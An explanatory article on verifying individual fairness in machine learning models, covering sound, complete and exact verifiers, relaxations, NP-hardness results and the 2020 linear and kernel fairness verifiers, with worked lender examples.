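# Sound but incomplete verifiers and exact verification in auditing machine learning models

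## What a verifier's answer means

In machine learning auditing, a verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained model has a given property, or to refute it with an example. A typical property is that the model never changes its decision when only a person's race or sex changes. Some verifiers are sound but incomplete: an auditor can trust them when they certify a model, but they may stop without an answer or run indefinitely. Exact verifiers always reach an answer in principle, but the computation they need can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Ordinary testing, by contrast, runs the model on sample inputs and checks for violations. What an auditor may conclude depends on which kind of program gave the answer and on definitions that vary from paper to paper.

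### The model and the property

The fairness literature deals mostly with structured data, such as a loan application written as a row of numbers. *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha, 2020) treats a model as a function f that takes n features and returns a number. A yes-or-no classifier uses only the sign of that number. Each feature has a domain, which is an interval of either whole numbers or real numbers, and an input is valid if every feature lies in its domain. For example, an application that lists 2.5 children is invalid because the number of children must be whole. The paper also assumes white-box access, meaning that the verifier can read all the model's parameters and so can write f as a formula. An auditor who can only submit applications and see the decisions has black-box access and cannot run this kind of verifier.

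The idea of individual fairness comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Their classifier M assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and they call it fair if, for every two people x and y,

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d measures how different two people are for the task at hand, and D measures how different their chances are. People who are nearly alike must get nearly the same chances. Most of the ethical judgement lies in choosing d, and Dwork and colleagues expected that a regulator would typically impose it, or a civil rights organisation would propose it, in public. They also said that justifying access to such a metric was one of the hardest parts of their framework.

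John and colleagues replaced the general metric with something a solver can handle, a threshold for each feature. (They let groups of features share a threshold, but it comes to the same thing.) A bias instance is a pair of valid inputs x and x′ such that

|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every feature i, and |f(x) − f(x′)| > δ.

The model is individually fair if no such pair exists. For a classifier, f is the decision and δ is zero, so the second condition means that the two people get different decisions.

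Setting εᵢ to infinity for the protected attribute and to zero for everything else lets the two inputs differ by any amount in race, for example, and in nothing else. This gives the simpler definition used in *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017), which requires the same output for any two individuals who differ only in the protected characteristic. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this is still the usual definition. Other settings are stricter. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022), which presents a verifier for neural networks, also allows small differences in the unprotected features, so two people five years apart in age can still count as similar. A model that passes this version also passes the simpler one, but the reverse need not hold.

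A single bias instance is enough for a model to fail individual fairness. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) gives the example of a toy hiring network with three inputs: interview score, sex and years of experience. A woman with a score of 1 and three years' experience gets a positive decision, while a man with the same record gets a negative one, so the network fails however well it treats everyone else. Group fairness compares the rates at which groups get an outcome, so biases in opposite directions can cancel out. Galhotra and colleagues point out that a lender could favour one race in one pair of applications and the other race in another pair, and still score zero for group discrimination.

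### Three outcomes

A verifier is sound if every model it certifies has the property. It is complete if it always stops with a correct answer, either a certificate or a real violation. Exact verification is both sound and complete. A run can end in one of three ways, and what each outcome proves depends on the verifier.

| Answer | Sound but incomplete verifier | Exact verifier | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
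| Certified | No bias instance exists | No bias instance exists | Out of reach, short of running every valid pair |
| Bias instance | The model is biased, provided that both inputs are valid and the real model treats them differently | The model is biased | The model is biased |
| Undecided | Nothing, in either direction | Cannot happen in principle; after a timeout, nothing | Nothing about the pairs that nobody ran |

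The middle row has a proviso because authors define "complete" differently. For John and colleagues, completeness requires both that the verifier terminates and that every bias instance it outputs is valid. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), makes termination a separate requirement but also treats false violations as incompleteness. A solver can therefore be sound in the survey's sense and still return "violated" for a model that has the property. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) instead rules out false violations in its definition of soundness. It defines a sound verifier as one that produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and a complete verifier as one that produces one or the other in finite time. A tool described as "sound" may therefore still report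 false violations, depending on the definition used. The auditor can easily check a reported violation by running the model on both inputs and confirming that they are valid.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) use a third, looser definition in *No Soundness in the Real World*, where a verifier is complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. A program that certified every model without checking it would be complete in this sense, so completeness means very little here unless the verifier is also sound.

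The names of the outcomes can also mislead. Biswas and Rajan give their solver the negated property, asking it to find two similar people who get different decisions. "SAT" (satisfiable) therefore means that the solver found such a pair, and "UNSAT" means that none exists, which is the desired result. Kim and colleagues reserve "falsified" for a set of inputs in which every person would get a different decision if the protected attribute changed. Their "undecided" covers everything between wholly fair and wholly unfair, including regions where the program has already found a real bias instance, so it does not mean "no violation found".

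Testing is the opposite of a sound but incomplete verifier, in that it can find violations but cannot certify that there are none. Dijkstra (1970) argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that tests can reveal bugs in a program but can never prove that none are left. His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. It has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. He argued that anyone who treats the circuit as a black box can only test a sample of inputs, and that the only hope of a convincing proof lies in using the circuit's internal structure. Verifiers need white-box access for the same reason.

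The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception for small domains, where testing every possible input is a proof. The toy hiring network has 60 possible applicants, who form 30 pairs, and a laptop could check them all at once. Real applications have far too many input combinations to test them all. John and colleagues ran 50,000 random tests on a linear credit model and found no bias, although their verifier had produced a valid bias instance for the same model. Szász and colleagues call a search for violations complete but not sound if it returns "true" when it finds none.

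A certificate is also limited, because it shows only that the model satisfies the definition. Dwork and colleagues observed that a classifier which gives everybody the same chances always satisfies their condition. *What's fair about individual fairness*, a conference poster, makes this an objection, using the example of a college admissions system that recommends rejecting every applicant. The system treats similar people similarly, but able applicants still have a legitimate complaint. A model that ignores age but relies on income and savings also satisfies the definition in which only the protected attribute may change, even if older applicants have more of both and so get more of the loans. A verifier cannot determine whether a property that allows this is acceptable.

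### Local and global properties

Most work on neural network verification has concerned a different property, robustness, which requires that a small change to an input, such as a slight distortion of an image, not change the label. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines the property locally, calling a network N robust at a given point x₀ if N(x) = N(x₀) for every x within distance δ of x₀. Here δ is a distance between inputs, unlike the δ in the bias definition. Because x₀ is fixed, the verifier has to search over only one unknown input, x.

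Fairness also has a local version, but it hardly needs a verifier. If the protected attribute has two values and nothing else may change, an auditor can check one applicant by running the model twice. The global version is harder because it requires every valid applicant to pass this check. No single input can violate it, since a refusal is unfair only by comparison with someone else's approval, so a verifier has to search over pairs of inputs, with neither fixed in advance.

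*CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) turns this back into an ordinary problem. It combines two copies of the network, with identical weights and no connections between them, and feeds x to one and x′ to the other. A final node computes the absolute difference of the two decisions, which is 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ. The model is fair if and only if this double network outputs 0 on every similar pair. Existing network verifiers can check this because each pair is a single, longer input to the double network. When only the protected attribute may change, the copies share all their other inputs, which removes the duplicated variables.

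Kim and colleagues explain that enlarging a robustness verifier's neighbourhood to cover the whole domain fails because the verifier would then try to prove that all inputs get the same label. That is false for any useful model, which has to approve some people and refuse others.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues could verify local robustness for networks of several hundred nodes, but global robustness only for networks of a few dozen. Checking global robustness required a second copy of the network, which doubled the number of variables, and a larger input region, which gave their solver fewer chances to simplify the network. Later work has made global properties more practical to verify, according to *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023).

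A global property can also be too strict. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income is above some line. Two applicants on opposite sides of the line, with incomes a dollar apart, get different decisions, so any income tolerance of a dollar or more makes them a bias instance. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) raises the same problem for robustness, noting that the global definition makes sense only with distance measures that avoid comparing inputs close to the decision border. Katz and colleagues avoided the problem by limiting how much the network's confidence may change, rather than forbidding any change of label. The problem does not arise when the tolerance is zero on all the unprotected features, which is a practical argument for the simpler definition of fairness.

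### A fair model that a relaxed verifier cannot certify

Sound verifiers often gain speed by working on a relaxation, an easier problem that allows every case of the original and some extra ones. A property proved for the relaxation also holds for the original, but a verifier can fail to prove a true property because one of the extra cases violates it. This can happen even with a very small model.

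Suppose a lender computes the score h − 2.5 + 0.3a and approves applicants whose score is positive. The variable h is a whole number from 0 to 5, perhaps years in the current job, and a is the protected attribute, either 0 or 1. The two members of a pair may differ only in a.

At h = 2 the scores are −0.5 for a = 0 and −0.2 for a = 1, so the lender refuses both applicants. At h = 3 they are 0.5 and 0.8, and the lender approves both. For the decision to flip, the score has to be negative at a = 0 and positive at a = 1, which requires h to lie between 2.2 and 2.5. No whole number does. The model is fair under the definition, even though it uses the protected attribute and always scores one group 0.3 higher. (If the lender used the score itself, to set an interest rate for instance, then every pair would be a bias instance for any δ below 0.3.)

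Whole-number constraints slow a solver down, so John and colleagues allow the verifier to drop some of them and let the affected features take fractional values. If the constraint on h is dropped, the solver can pick h = 2.3, where the scores are −0.2 and 0.1 and the decision flips. This counterexample in the relaxed problem is spurious because no valid applicant has h = 2.3.

More computing time will not help. The product of the two scores, (h − 2.5)(h − 2.2), is negative exactly when the decisions differ, so to certify the model the verifier has to show that the product never falls below zero. If h must be a whole number, the smallest value is 0.1, at h = 2. If h can be a fraction, the smallest value is −0.0225, at h = 2.35. This is the true minimum of the relaxed problem, so no tighter bound on that problem can raise it to zero. The verifier can reject h = 2.35 as invalid and search again,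 but every flip it finds will lie between 2.2 and 2.5, where there are no whole numbers, so it ends undecided even though the model is fair.

Because h is a whole number, an exact verifier can split the problem into h ≤ 2 and h ≥ 3. In the lower part both scores are at most −0.2, and in the upper part both are at least 0.5. Neither part contains a flip, even with fractions allowed, so the verifier certifies the model.

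If the weight on a rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the decision flips for h between 1.9 and 2.5. This range includes the whole number h = 2, where the scores are −0.5 and 0.1, so there is a real bias instance. But a relaxed solver that minimises the product will return h = 2.2, which is spurious again. Unless the verifier also tries h = 2, it returns "undecided" for this biased lender, just as it did for the fair one.

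## Theorems on the cost of exact verification and the use of relaxations

Splitting one whole-number feature into two ranges was enough to certify the small lender. Larger models can need exponentially many splits, and several theorems show that no exact method is likely to avoid this for every model.

### Arbitrary programs and trained models

No exact verifier can exist for arbitrary programs. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every program whether the function that program computes has a given property, unless all such functions have the property or none do. John and colleagues point out that this makes individual fairness undecidable if the model can be any program.

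Suppose a lender first runs an arbitrary program P. If P stops, the lender approves applicants with a = 1 and refuses those with a = 0, so it is biased. If P runs forever, nobody gets a decision, so no bias instance exists. No exact verifier can exist for all such lenders, because it would determine whether P stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every P.

A trained model is a much narrower kind of program. Its weights are fixed, and a feedforward network passes its input through a set number of layers, so it always stops after the same number of steps. If every feature has finitely many possible values, a verifier can decide whether a property holds by running the model on every valid pair, as with the toy hiring network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) did this for mathematical functions of a single number, checking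 properties on all of the roughly four billion possible 32-bit inputs.

Two such inputs give 2⁶⁴ combinations, about a thousand times as many as for Dijkstra's multiplier, which was already too large to test in full. So the obstacle to exactly verifying a fixed model on a finite domain is the amount of computation required, not Rice's theorem.

Verification becomes undecidable again when the computation has no length limit. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that a network only four neurons wide can simulate any computer program if it repeatedly takes its own output as its next input. With no limit on the number of rounds, no program can decide whether such a network ever reaches a forbidden output.

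In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) proved a similar result for transformer encoders, a type of network that reads text. If the text can be of any length and the encoder's components are expressive enough, no program can decide whether some text makes the encoder give a particular answer. The question becomes decidable if the text's length is limited or if the encoder uses fixed-width arithmetic, in which every number has a set number of bits, as on real computers. Even then, they proved that some cases need more than polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). They also note that undecidability does not rule out incomplete methods. Neither undecidability result applies to a loan application with a fixed list of fields, scored in a single pass.

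### A logic puzzle written as a network

Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks. Each neuron in such a network computes a weighted sum s of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs ReLU(s), which is s if s is positive and 0 otherwise. In their 2017 paper introducing the solver Reluplex, Katz and colleagues gave a proof that verifying these networks is NP-hard.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem. A polynomial-time method for one would give a polynomial-time method for all, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

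A verifier checks whether a violation exists. If one does, the violation itself is the evidence, and anyone can check it by running the model. When there is no violation, nobody knows of comparably short evidence that works for every network. An auditor can therefore quickly check a bias instance that someone else found, but may have to repeat the whole computation to check a certificate that none exists.

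The proof of NP-hardness translates 3-SAT formulas into networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark called SAT ReLU that carries out this translation. Each formula has v variables that can be true or false and c clauses such as "p or q or not r". The formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes every clause true. Deciding whether such a formula is satisfiable is an NP-complete problem.

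The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Its hidden neurons do two jobs:

- One neuron per clause detects whether the clause is false. For "p or q or not r" it computes ReLU(r − p − q). This is 1 when p and q are 0 and r is 1, which is the only way to make the clause false, and 0 for the other seven combinations. The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of these neurons. It equals 1 if every clause is true and is 0 or less otherwise.
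- Two neurons per variable detect fractional inputs. They compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x − 1), and the difference between them is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive everywhere in between. The second output, y₂, is the sum of these differences.

The network has c + 2v hidden neurons. The formula is satisfiable if and only if some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. The translation takes polynomial time, so a polynomial-time exact verifier would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

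The problem is hard because the inputs cannot be fractions. If the verifier ignores y₂, it can set every input to 0.5. The clause neuron above then computes ReLU(0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5), which is 0, and the neuron for every other clause of three different variables also outputs 0. Every formula therefore appears satisfiable, just as the fair lender appeared biased once an applicant could have 2.3 years in the job.

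One of the early proofs also failed to rule out fractions. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Katz and colleagues tried to force each input close to 0 or 1 by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) ≤ ε for a small ε. But every x between 0 and 1 meets this requirement. At x = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, for example, the left side is 0. The neurons described above fix the problem. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) also reports flaws in the early proofs and repairs them, but finds no reason to doubt the result itself.

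A small change turns the puzzle into a fairness problem. Let the variables be yes-or-no fields on an application, and let the lender approve when y₁ + a − 1.5 is positive. If an applicant's fields satisfy the formula, y₁ is 1, so the score is −0.5 at a = 0 and 0.5 at a = 1, and the decision flips. If they do not, y₁ is at most 0 and the lender refuses in both cases. The lender is biased exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so certifying individual fairness is hard even when only the protected attribute may change. (The network no longer needs y₂, because fractional applications are invalid.)

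Polynomial models are no easier. John and colleagues state that verification is NP-hard for polynomials of degree 2 or more, and a short construction shows why. Take yes-or-no fields x₁ to xₙ, whole-number weights w₁ to wₙ and a whole-number target T, and let the score be

(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ − T)² + 0.25 − 0.5a.

If the weighted sum differs from T, the square is at least 1 and the lender approves everyone. If it equals T, the score is 0.25 at a = 0 and −0.25 at a = 1. Finding a bias instance therefore means finding a subset of the weights that adds up to T, which is another NP-complete problem.

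Later work showed that exact verification is hard even for small, simple networks. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) extends the hardness result to networks with a single layer and to simple properties, under conditions on the weights that practical networks easily meet. Bournez and colleagues proved that verification is still NP-complete for ordinary feedforward networks four neurons wide.

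Other kinds of network can be even harder to verify. Some replace the sharp corner of the ReLU with a smooth curve such as the sigmoid or tanh. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) shows that, for a certain set of smooth functions, an exact verifier exists if and only if a program can decide all statements about real numbers that involve the exponential function. Whether such a program exists is an open problem posed by the logician Alfred Tarski. The paper also cites a result that quantised networks, which store numbers in a few bits, can be PSPACE-hard to verify. Most researchers believe PSPACE contains harder problems than NP. If so, verification can be harder over a finite domain than over the real numbers.

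### Counting the cases

An exact verifier for a ReLU network can work by cases. Each neuron is either active, when its output equals its input s, or inactive, when its output is 0. Once the verifier fixes every neuron's state, the network is linear. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that the question for a linear network reduces to linear programming, which takes polynomial time. With n neurons there are 2ⁿ combinations of states, or about 10³⁰ for 100 neurons. A fairness query on pairs of inputs needs two copies of the network, which squares that number.

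Many combinations of neuron states never occur. Some neurons stay in the same state over the whole domain, so the verifier does not need to split them. Others cannot switch independently. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a flat boundary in the space of inputs. With three inputs, 100 neurons divide that space into at most 166,751 regions, which a verifier could check. With 20 inputs, the limit rises to about 7 × 10²⁰.

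Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give n^((ℓ−1)d) as the general limit on how fast the number of regions grows for a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer. They also prove that, if the exponential time hypothesis is true, checking the regions one by one is essentially the best possible method in the worst case. The hypothesis is the widely held assumption that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables.

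Their results show that exact verification takes time polynomial in the number of neurons when both the depth and the number of inputs are fixed. It remains hard when only one is fixed, as in networks with one hidden layer and many inputs, or a single input and many layers.

### Why a relaxation can certify but not refute

Relaxations avoid the case analysis, but they sometimes fail to decide whether a model is biased. Let F be the set of valid, similar pairs (x, x′), and let D* be the smallest value of f(x) − f(x′) over F. Since either member of a pair can come first, the model is biased exactly when D* < −δ.

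Now replace F with a larger set R that contains it, for example by allowing fractional numbers of children. Let D_R be the smallest value over R. The pair that gives D* is also in R, so the minimum over R is at least as low:

D_R ≤ D*.

If D_R ≥ −δ, then D* ≥ −δ, and the model is fair. If D_R < −δ, then D* may lie on either side of the threshold, so the result is inconclusive. A proven lower bound on D_R is enough to certify fairness if the bound is at least −δ, so the verifier need not compute D_R exactly. Gradient descent and similar searches cannot supply such a bound, because the lowest value they find is only an upper bound on the minimum.

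The same argument applies when the verifier relaxes the network instead of the inputs. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, prove it in this form and give a standard relaxation of the ReLU. For a neuron whose input s lies between −1 and 1, the verifier replaces the rule t = ReLU(s) with three inequalities:

t ≥ 0, t ≥ s and t ≤ (s + 1)/2.

At s = 0 the real neuron outputs 0, but the inequalities allow any output up to 0.5. Suppose the model is this one neuron, and the verifier uses two copies of it to compare two identical applicants. Under the relaxation, one copy can output 0 and the other 0.5, so the relaxed minimum of the difference between their outputs is −0.5, although the true difference is always 0. If the verifier splits the problem at s = 0, the neuron is linear on each side and the error disappears.

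Better relaxations can reduce the number of undecided answers, but probably cannot eliminate them. Suppose a sound verifier always finished in polynomial time and certified every fair model. Any model it failed to certify would then be biased, so the verifier would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, every sound polynomial-time verifier must therefore leave some fair models uncertified.

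### When refinement stops

If a verifier's result is inconclusive, it can refine its relaxation, for instance by splitting the domain into smaller pieces, and run again. If the lower bounds rise towards D* under refinement, whether the verifier ever finishes depends on the gap between D* and the threshold −δ.

If D* is strictly above −δ, the verifier must succeed. For example, if δ is 0.1 and the largest difference between two similar people is 0.08, then D* is −0.08, and the verifier can certify the model once its bound is within 0.02 of D*. If D* is strictly below −δ, the bounds can never reach the threshold, and the verifier has to find a real bias instance. When f is continuous, a search over finer and finer grids eventually finds one, because pairs close enough to the worst pair are also bias instances.

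If D* equals −δ exactly, the model is fair, but the bounds may approach the threshold forever without reaching it. This is common for classifiers. As with the small lender, the verifier can look for a flip by checking whether the product of the two scores falls below zero. If a lender ignores the protected attribute, the two scores are equal and their product is a square, whose minimum is 0 if any valid applicant scores exactly zero. When the score depends continuously on income, and income can take any value in a range, such an applicant exists whenever a change in income alone can turn a refusal into an approval, because the score must pass through zero between the two incomes.

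For example, let the score be h − 2, where h is any real number from 0 to 5, and suppose that the verifier bounds the two scores separately, multiplies the ranges and halves any interval that it cannot settle. On the whole interval each score lies between −2 and 3, so the lower bound on the product is −6. Further halving narrows the undecided interval as follows:

| Undecided interval for h | Lower bound on the product |
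|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | −6 |
| 0 to 2.5 | −1 |
| 1.25 to 2.5 | −0.375 |
| 1.875 to 2.5 | −0.0625 |
| 1.875 to 2.1875 | −0.0234 |

The cuts never fall exactly on 2, so one interval always has 2 in its interior and its bound is always negative. The verifier runs for ever on a lender that never even looks at the protected attribute. (A verifier that noticed that the two scores were the same expression would finish at once.)

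If h must be a whole number, the process ends once the interval is 1.25 to 2.5, because 2 is the only whole number left and the verifier can run the model there. Splitting ReLU neurons also ends without a gap, because the problem is exact once the verifier has fixed every neuron's state. By contrast, the sum-of-squares bounds that John and colleagues use for polynomial models come as close as desired to the true minimum, but there is no known limit on the number of refinements needed, so that verifier may never stop.

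### Verification to within a tolerance

A verifier can avoid running forever by accepting a small margin of error τ. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that bounds the true minimum from below and above. Relaxations give the lower bound, and running a solver on the exact network gives the upper bound, since every point the solver finds is a real input with its real output. The verifier splits the problem until the bounds are at most τ apart or one of them settles the question.

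This method has three possible outcomes when applied to fairness. If the lower bound reaches −δ, the model is fair. If the upper bound falls below −δ, the verifier has found a real instance of bias. Otherwise, the method stops with −δ between the two bounds, which are at most τ apart. This leaves the original question undecided, but the lower bound is at least −δ − τ, so no two similar people get scores that differ by more than δ + τ. For a lender that sets interest rates, a guarantee of 0.26 percentage points may be as useful as one of 0.25. The guarantee is less useful for a yes-or-no decision, because two nearly equal scores can still fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.

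John and colleagues use a tolerance in their verifier for models built from bell-shaped functions. The verifier reports "no bias" when the lower bound is at least −2 × 10⁻⁸, because they assume that no bias instance of interest has a smaller difference in scores.

A tolerance also makes smooth networks easier to handle in theory. Bournez and colleagues define a version of the problem in which the verifier must answer "yes" if some output comes within τ of the forbidden region and "no" if every output stays more than 2τ away. Either answer is acceptable in between. For sigmoid, tanh and most other common smooth functions, this version is NP-complete, even for networks six neurons wide. The tolerance therefore removes the doubt about whether any exact method exists, but the worst case is still hard. The type of tolerance also matters. Froese and colleagues proved that estimating a ReLU network's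 maximum output to within any constant factor, however large, is NP-hard.

Tolerances can also lead to conflicting results between verifiers. Earlier editions of the verification competition accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small fixed amount. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the problem, so one verifier could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a "violation" of it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the constraints exactly. If its output misses by no more than 10⁻⁴, the verifier still gets full points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise a verifier that certified the property.

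### Worst cases and typical models

Because exact verification is NP-hard, no exact method runs in polynomial time on every network unless P = NP. Gokavarapu and colleagues go further and state that every complete verifier needs exponential time on some networks. NP-hardness alone does not prove this, which requires a stronger assumption such as the exponential time hypothesis. An auditor cannot use either claim to predict how long it will take to verify a particular trained model.

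The networks in the proofs can be easier to verify than they look. The 2026 competition included 100 SAT ReLU problems with up to 100 variables and five clauses per variable. Those settings allow up to 700 hidden neurons, and 700 neurons have more than 10²¹⁰ combinations of states. Four of the thirteen verifiers still solved all 100 problems.

How the formulas were made may help explain this. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, which presents closely related problems, builds each unsatisfiable formula by starting from the contradiction "p and not p" and repeatedly replacing a clause with two longer ones, one adding "or q" and the other "or not q". Merging the pairs in reverse order recovers the contradiction, so every such formula has a short refutation. If the competition's formulas came from the same procedure, they are far from the hardest of their size.

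Trained networks can be harder in practice. For the same competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran one of the strongest exact verifiers on 60,000 local robustness questions about six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. It settled about 95 per cent of them. The competition then used 60 of these questions, chosen to include many hard ones, and the best verifier settled 38.

Size alone did not determine how hard a classifier was to verify. Two of the six classifiers had the same architecture and training images, but one was trained to resist changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel and the other changes of up to 8/255. The verifier ran out of time on 6.6 per cent of the questions about the first and 1.3 per cent of those about the second, although the questions about the second covered a much larger range of inputs.

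## The 2020 fairness verifiers for linear and kernel models

In 2020, John and colleagues published three fairness verifiers for models much simpler than deep networks. One handles linear models, which add up weighted features. The other two handle kernel models, which score an application by comparing it with stored training examples called support vectors. The paper is a useful case study because it applies one exact method and two approximate ones to the same question and gives enough detail for a reader to check the certificates.

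### One minimum for each pair of protected values

All three verifiers look for the smallest value of

f(x) − f(x′)

over all pairs of valid, similar inputs. This is the D* of the earlier theorems, so a proven lower bound of at least −δ certifies the model. The general algorithm keeps only some of the discrete features exact:

1. Choose the discrete features to keep exact, such as race and sex, and let the others take fractional values.
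2. List every pair of values (v, v′) that the exact features can take in two similar inputs.
3. For each pair, fix those values and compute a lower bound ℓ on the difference, with all the other features free to vary.
4. If ℓ is below −δ, look for two inputs whose difference equals ℓ.
5. If every ℓ is at least −δ, answer "no bias". If step 4 produced two valid inputs, return them as a bias instance. Otherwise the model is undecided, and the verifier can try again with tighter bounds.

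The list in step 2 grows quickly. If race has five values and sex has two, there are ten combinations and so 100 ordered pairs. Keeping ten more features exact, each with four values and no tolerance, raises the number of problems to about 105 million.

The threshold matters even more than the length of the list. An input is always similar to itself, and f(x) − f(x) is 0, so D* is never above 0. When δ is 0, a fair model has a D* of exactly 0. If a numerical solver's bound could then be wrong by 10⁻¹², a verifier that allowed for this error would subtract it from the bound, get a negative number, and certify no model. This is a deduction from the paper's formulas, not one of its results, but it affects most of the certificates in the experiment.

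### Linear models

For a linear regression model, f(x) = w·x + b and the difference is w·(x − x′). John and colleagues give this to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which are linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Such solvers always find the true minimum, though they may need exponential time, so the verifier is exact. (The paper's abstract calls the linear verifier incomplete, which is true once it lets whole-number features take fractions.)

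This particular problem does not actually need a solver. The domains and thresholds limit each feature separately, so each term wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) reaches its minimum independently of the others. If mᵢ is the largest difference that two valid, similar inputs can have in feature i, then

D* = −(|w₁|m₁ + … + |wₙ|mₙ).

Suppose a lender's interest rate differs by 0.1 percentage points between the sexes and by 0.02 points per year of age, with a tolerance of five years on age. An auditor can calculate by hand that D* is −(0.1 + 0.02 × 5) = −0.2, so the lender passes if δ is 0.25.

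A linear classifier takes the sign of a score g(x) = w·x + b. Two inputs x and x′ get different decisions when their scores have opposite signs, so John and colleagues minimise the product g(x)g(x′) and check whether the minimum is below 0. They state that the quadratic part of this product is positive semidefinite, meaning it is never negative. This is wrong, because with one feature, a weight of 1 and b = 0, the inputs 1 and −1 give a product of −1. If the quadratic part were never negative, the check could also never find bias when b = 0, since the evidence of bias is a negative product.

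The mistake matters because solvers handle convex and non-convex problems differently. If the quadratic part is positive semidefinite, the problem is convex, and any local minimum is also global. For non-convex problems, Bliek, Bonami and Lodi (2014) explain in *Solving Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming problems with IBM-CPLEX* that CPLEX, the commercial solver John and colleagues used, has been able to find a global minimum since 2013. It replaces each product with linear limits and splits the variables' ranges until the limits are tight enough. The user has to request this. Otherwise, CPLEX stops with a message that the objective is not convex and offers a choice between a local and a global search, as Mili12 (2018) shows in *CPLEX Error 5002*, a question on the solver's user forum. Only a global search would support a certificate, because a local minimum may lie above the global one.

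Exact verification of linear classifiers survives the mistake, because linear conditions can express the same question. The verifier can maximise t subject to

g(x) ≤ −t and g(x′) ≥ t

over valid, similar pairs. If the largest t is positive, the pair that attains it is a bias instance. If not, no two similar people have scores on opposite sides of the cutoff. This is an ordinary mixed-integer linear program, and if every feature may take fractions a solver can settle it in polynomial time.

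There is an even shorter route when only the protected attribute may change. If changing it can move the score by p, the decision flips for anyone whose other features put the score within a band of width p next to the cutoff. If some feature varies continuously and can move the score across the cutoff, somebody falls in that band however narrow it is. A relaxed linear classifier that approves some people and refuses others therefore passes only if its weight on the protected attribute is 0. An auditor with white-box access can read that weight directly.

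### Polynomial kernels and sums of squares

A kernel is a function that measures how alike two inputs are. A model with a polynomial kernel computes

f(x) = Σ wᵢyᵢ(a xᵢ·x + b)ᵈ,

where xᵢ is a support vector, yᵢ is its label (1 or −1), wᵢ is its weight, and a and b are constants. Multiplied out, this is a polynomial of degree d in the applicant's features. The difference f(x) − f(x′) is then a polynomial in twice as many variables, and finding its true minimum is NP-hard.

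John and colleagues bound the minimum with sums of squares. Write each condition on the inputs as a polynomial c that must be at least 0. The condition that income is at most 100, for instance, becomes 100 − income ≥ 0. The solver then looks for the largest number γ for which

f(x) − f(x′) − γ = σ₀ + σ₁c₁ + … + σₘcₘ,

where every σ is a sum of squared polynomials. Squares are never negative, and the c's are never negative for valid, similar pairs, so neither is the right-hand side. The difference is therefore at least γ.

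For a small example, let f(x) = x² and require x and x′ to be equal. The difference is obviously 0, but the solver has to prove it from two conditions, x − x′ ≥ 0 and x′ − x ≥ 0. With s = x + x′, it can use

x² − x′² = ¼(s + 1)²(x − x′) + ¼(s − 1)²(x′ − x).

Expanding both sides confirms this. Each term on the right is a square times a quantity that is nonnegative under the conditions, so the bound γ = 0 holds.

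If the solver may use only polynomial terms up to degree 2, the multipliers of the two conditions have to be constants, and no bound exists. The solver needs terms up to degree 4 to find the proof above. The verifier refines its bounds by raising the degree, but there is no known limit on the degree that a model may need.

Each increase in the proof's degree requires much more computation. With 20 features, a pair of inputs has 40 variables. A proof of degree 4 then involves a matrix with 861 rows and 135,751 different coefficients. At degree 6, the matrix has 12,341 rows and more than nine million coefficients. The verifier can also force a feature to be a whole number from 0 to k by adding the equation x(x − 1)…(x − k) = 0, but John and colleagues warn that this takes a great deal of computation unless k is small.

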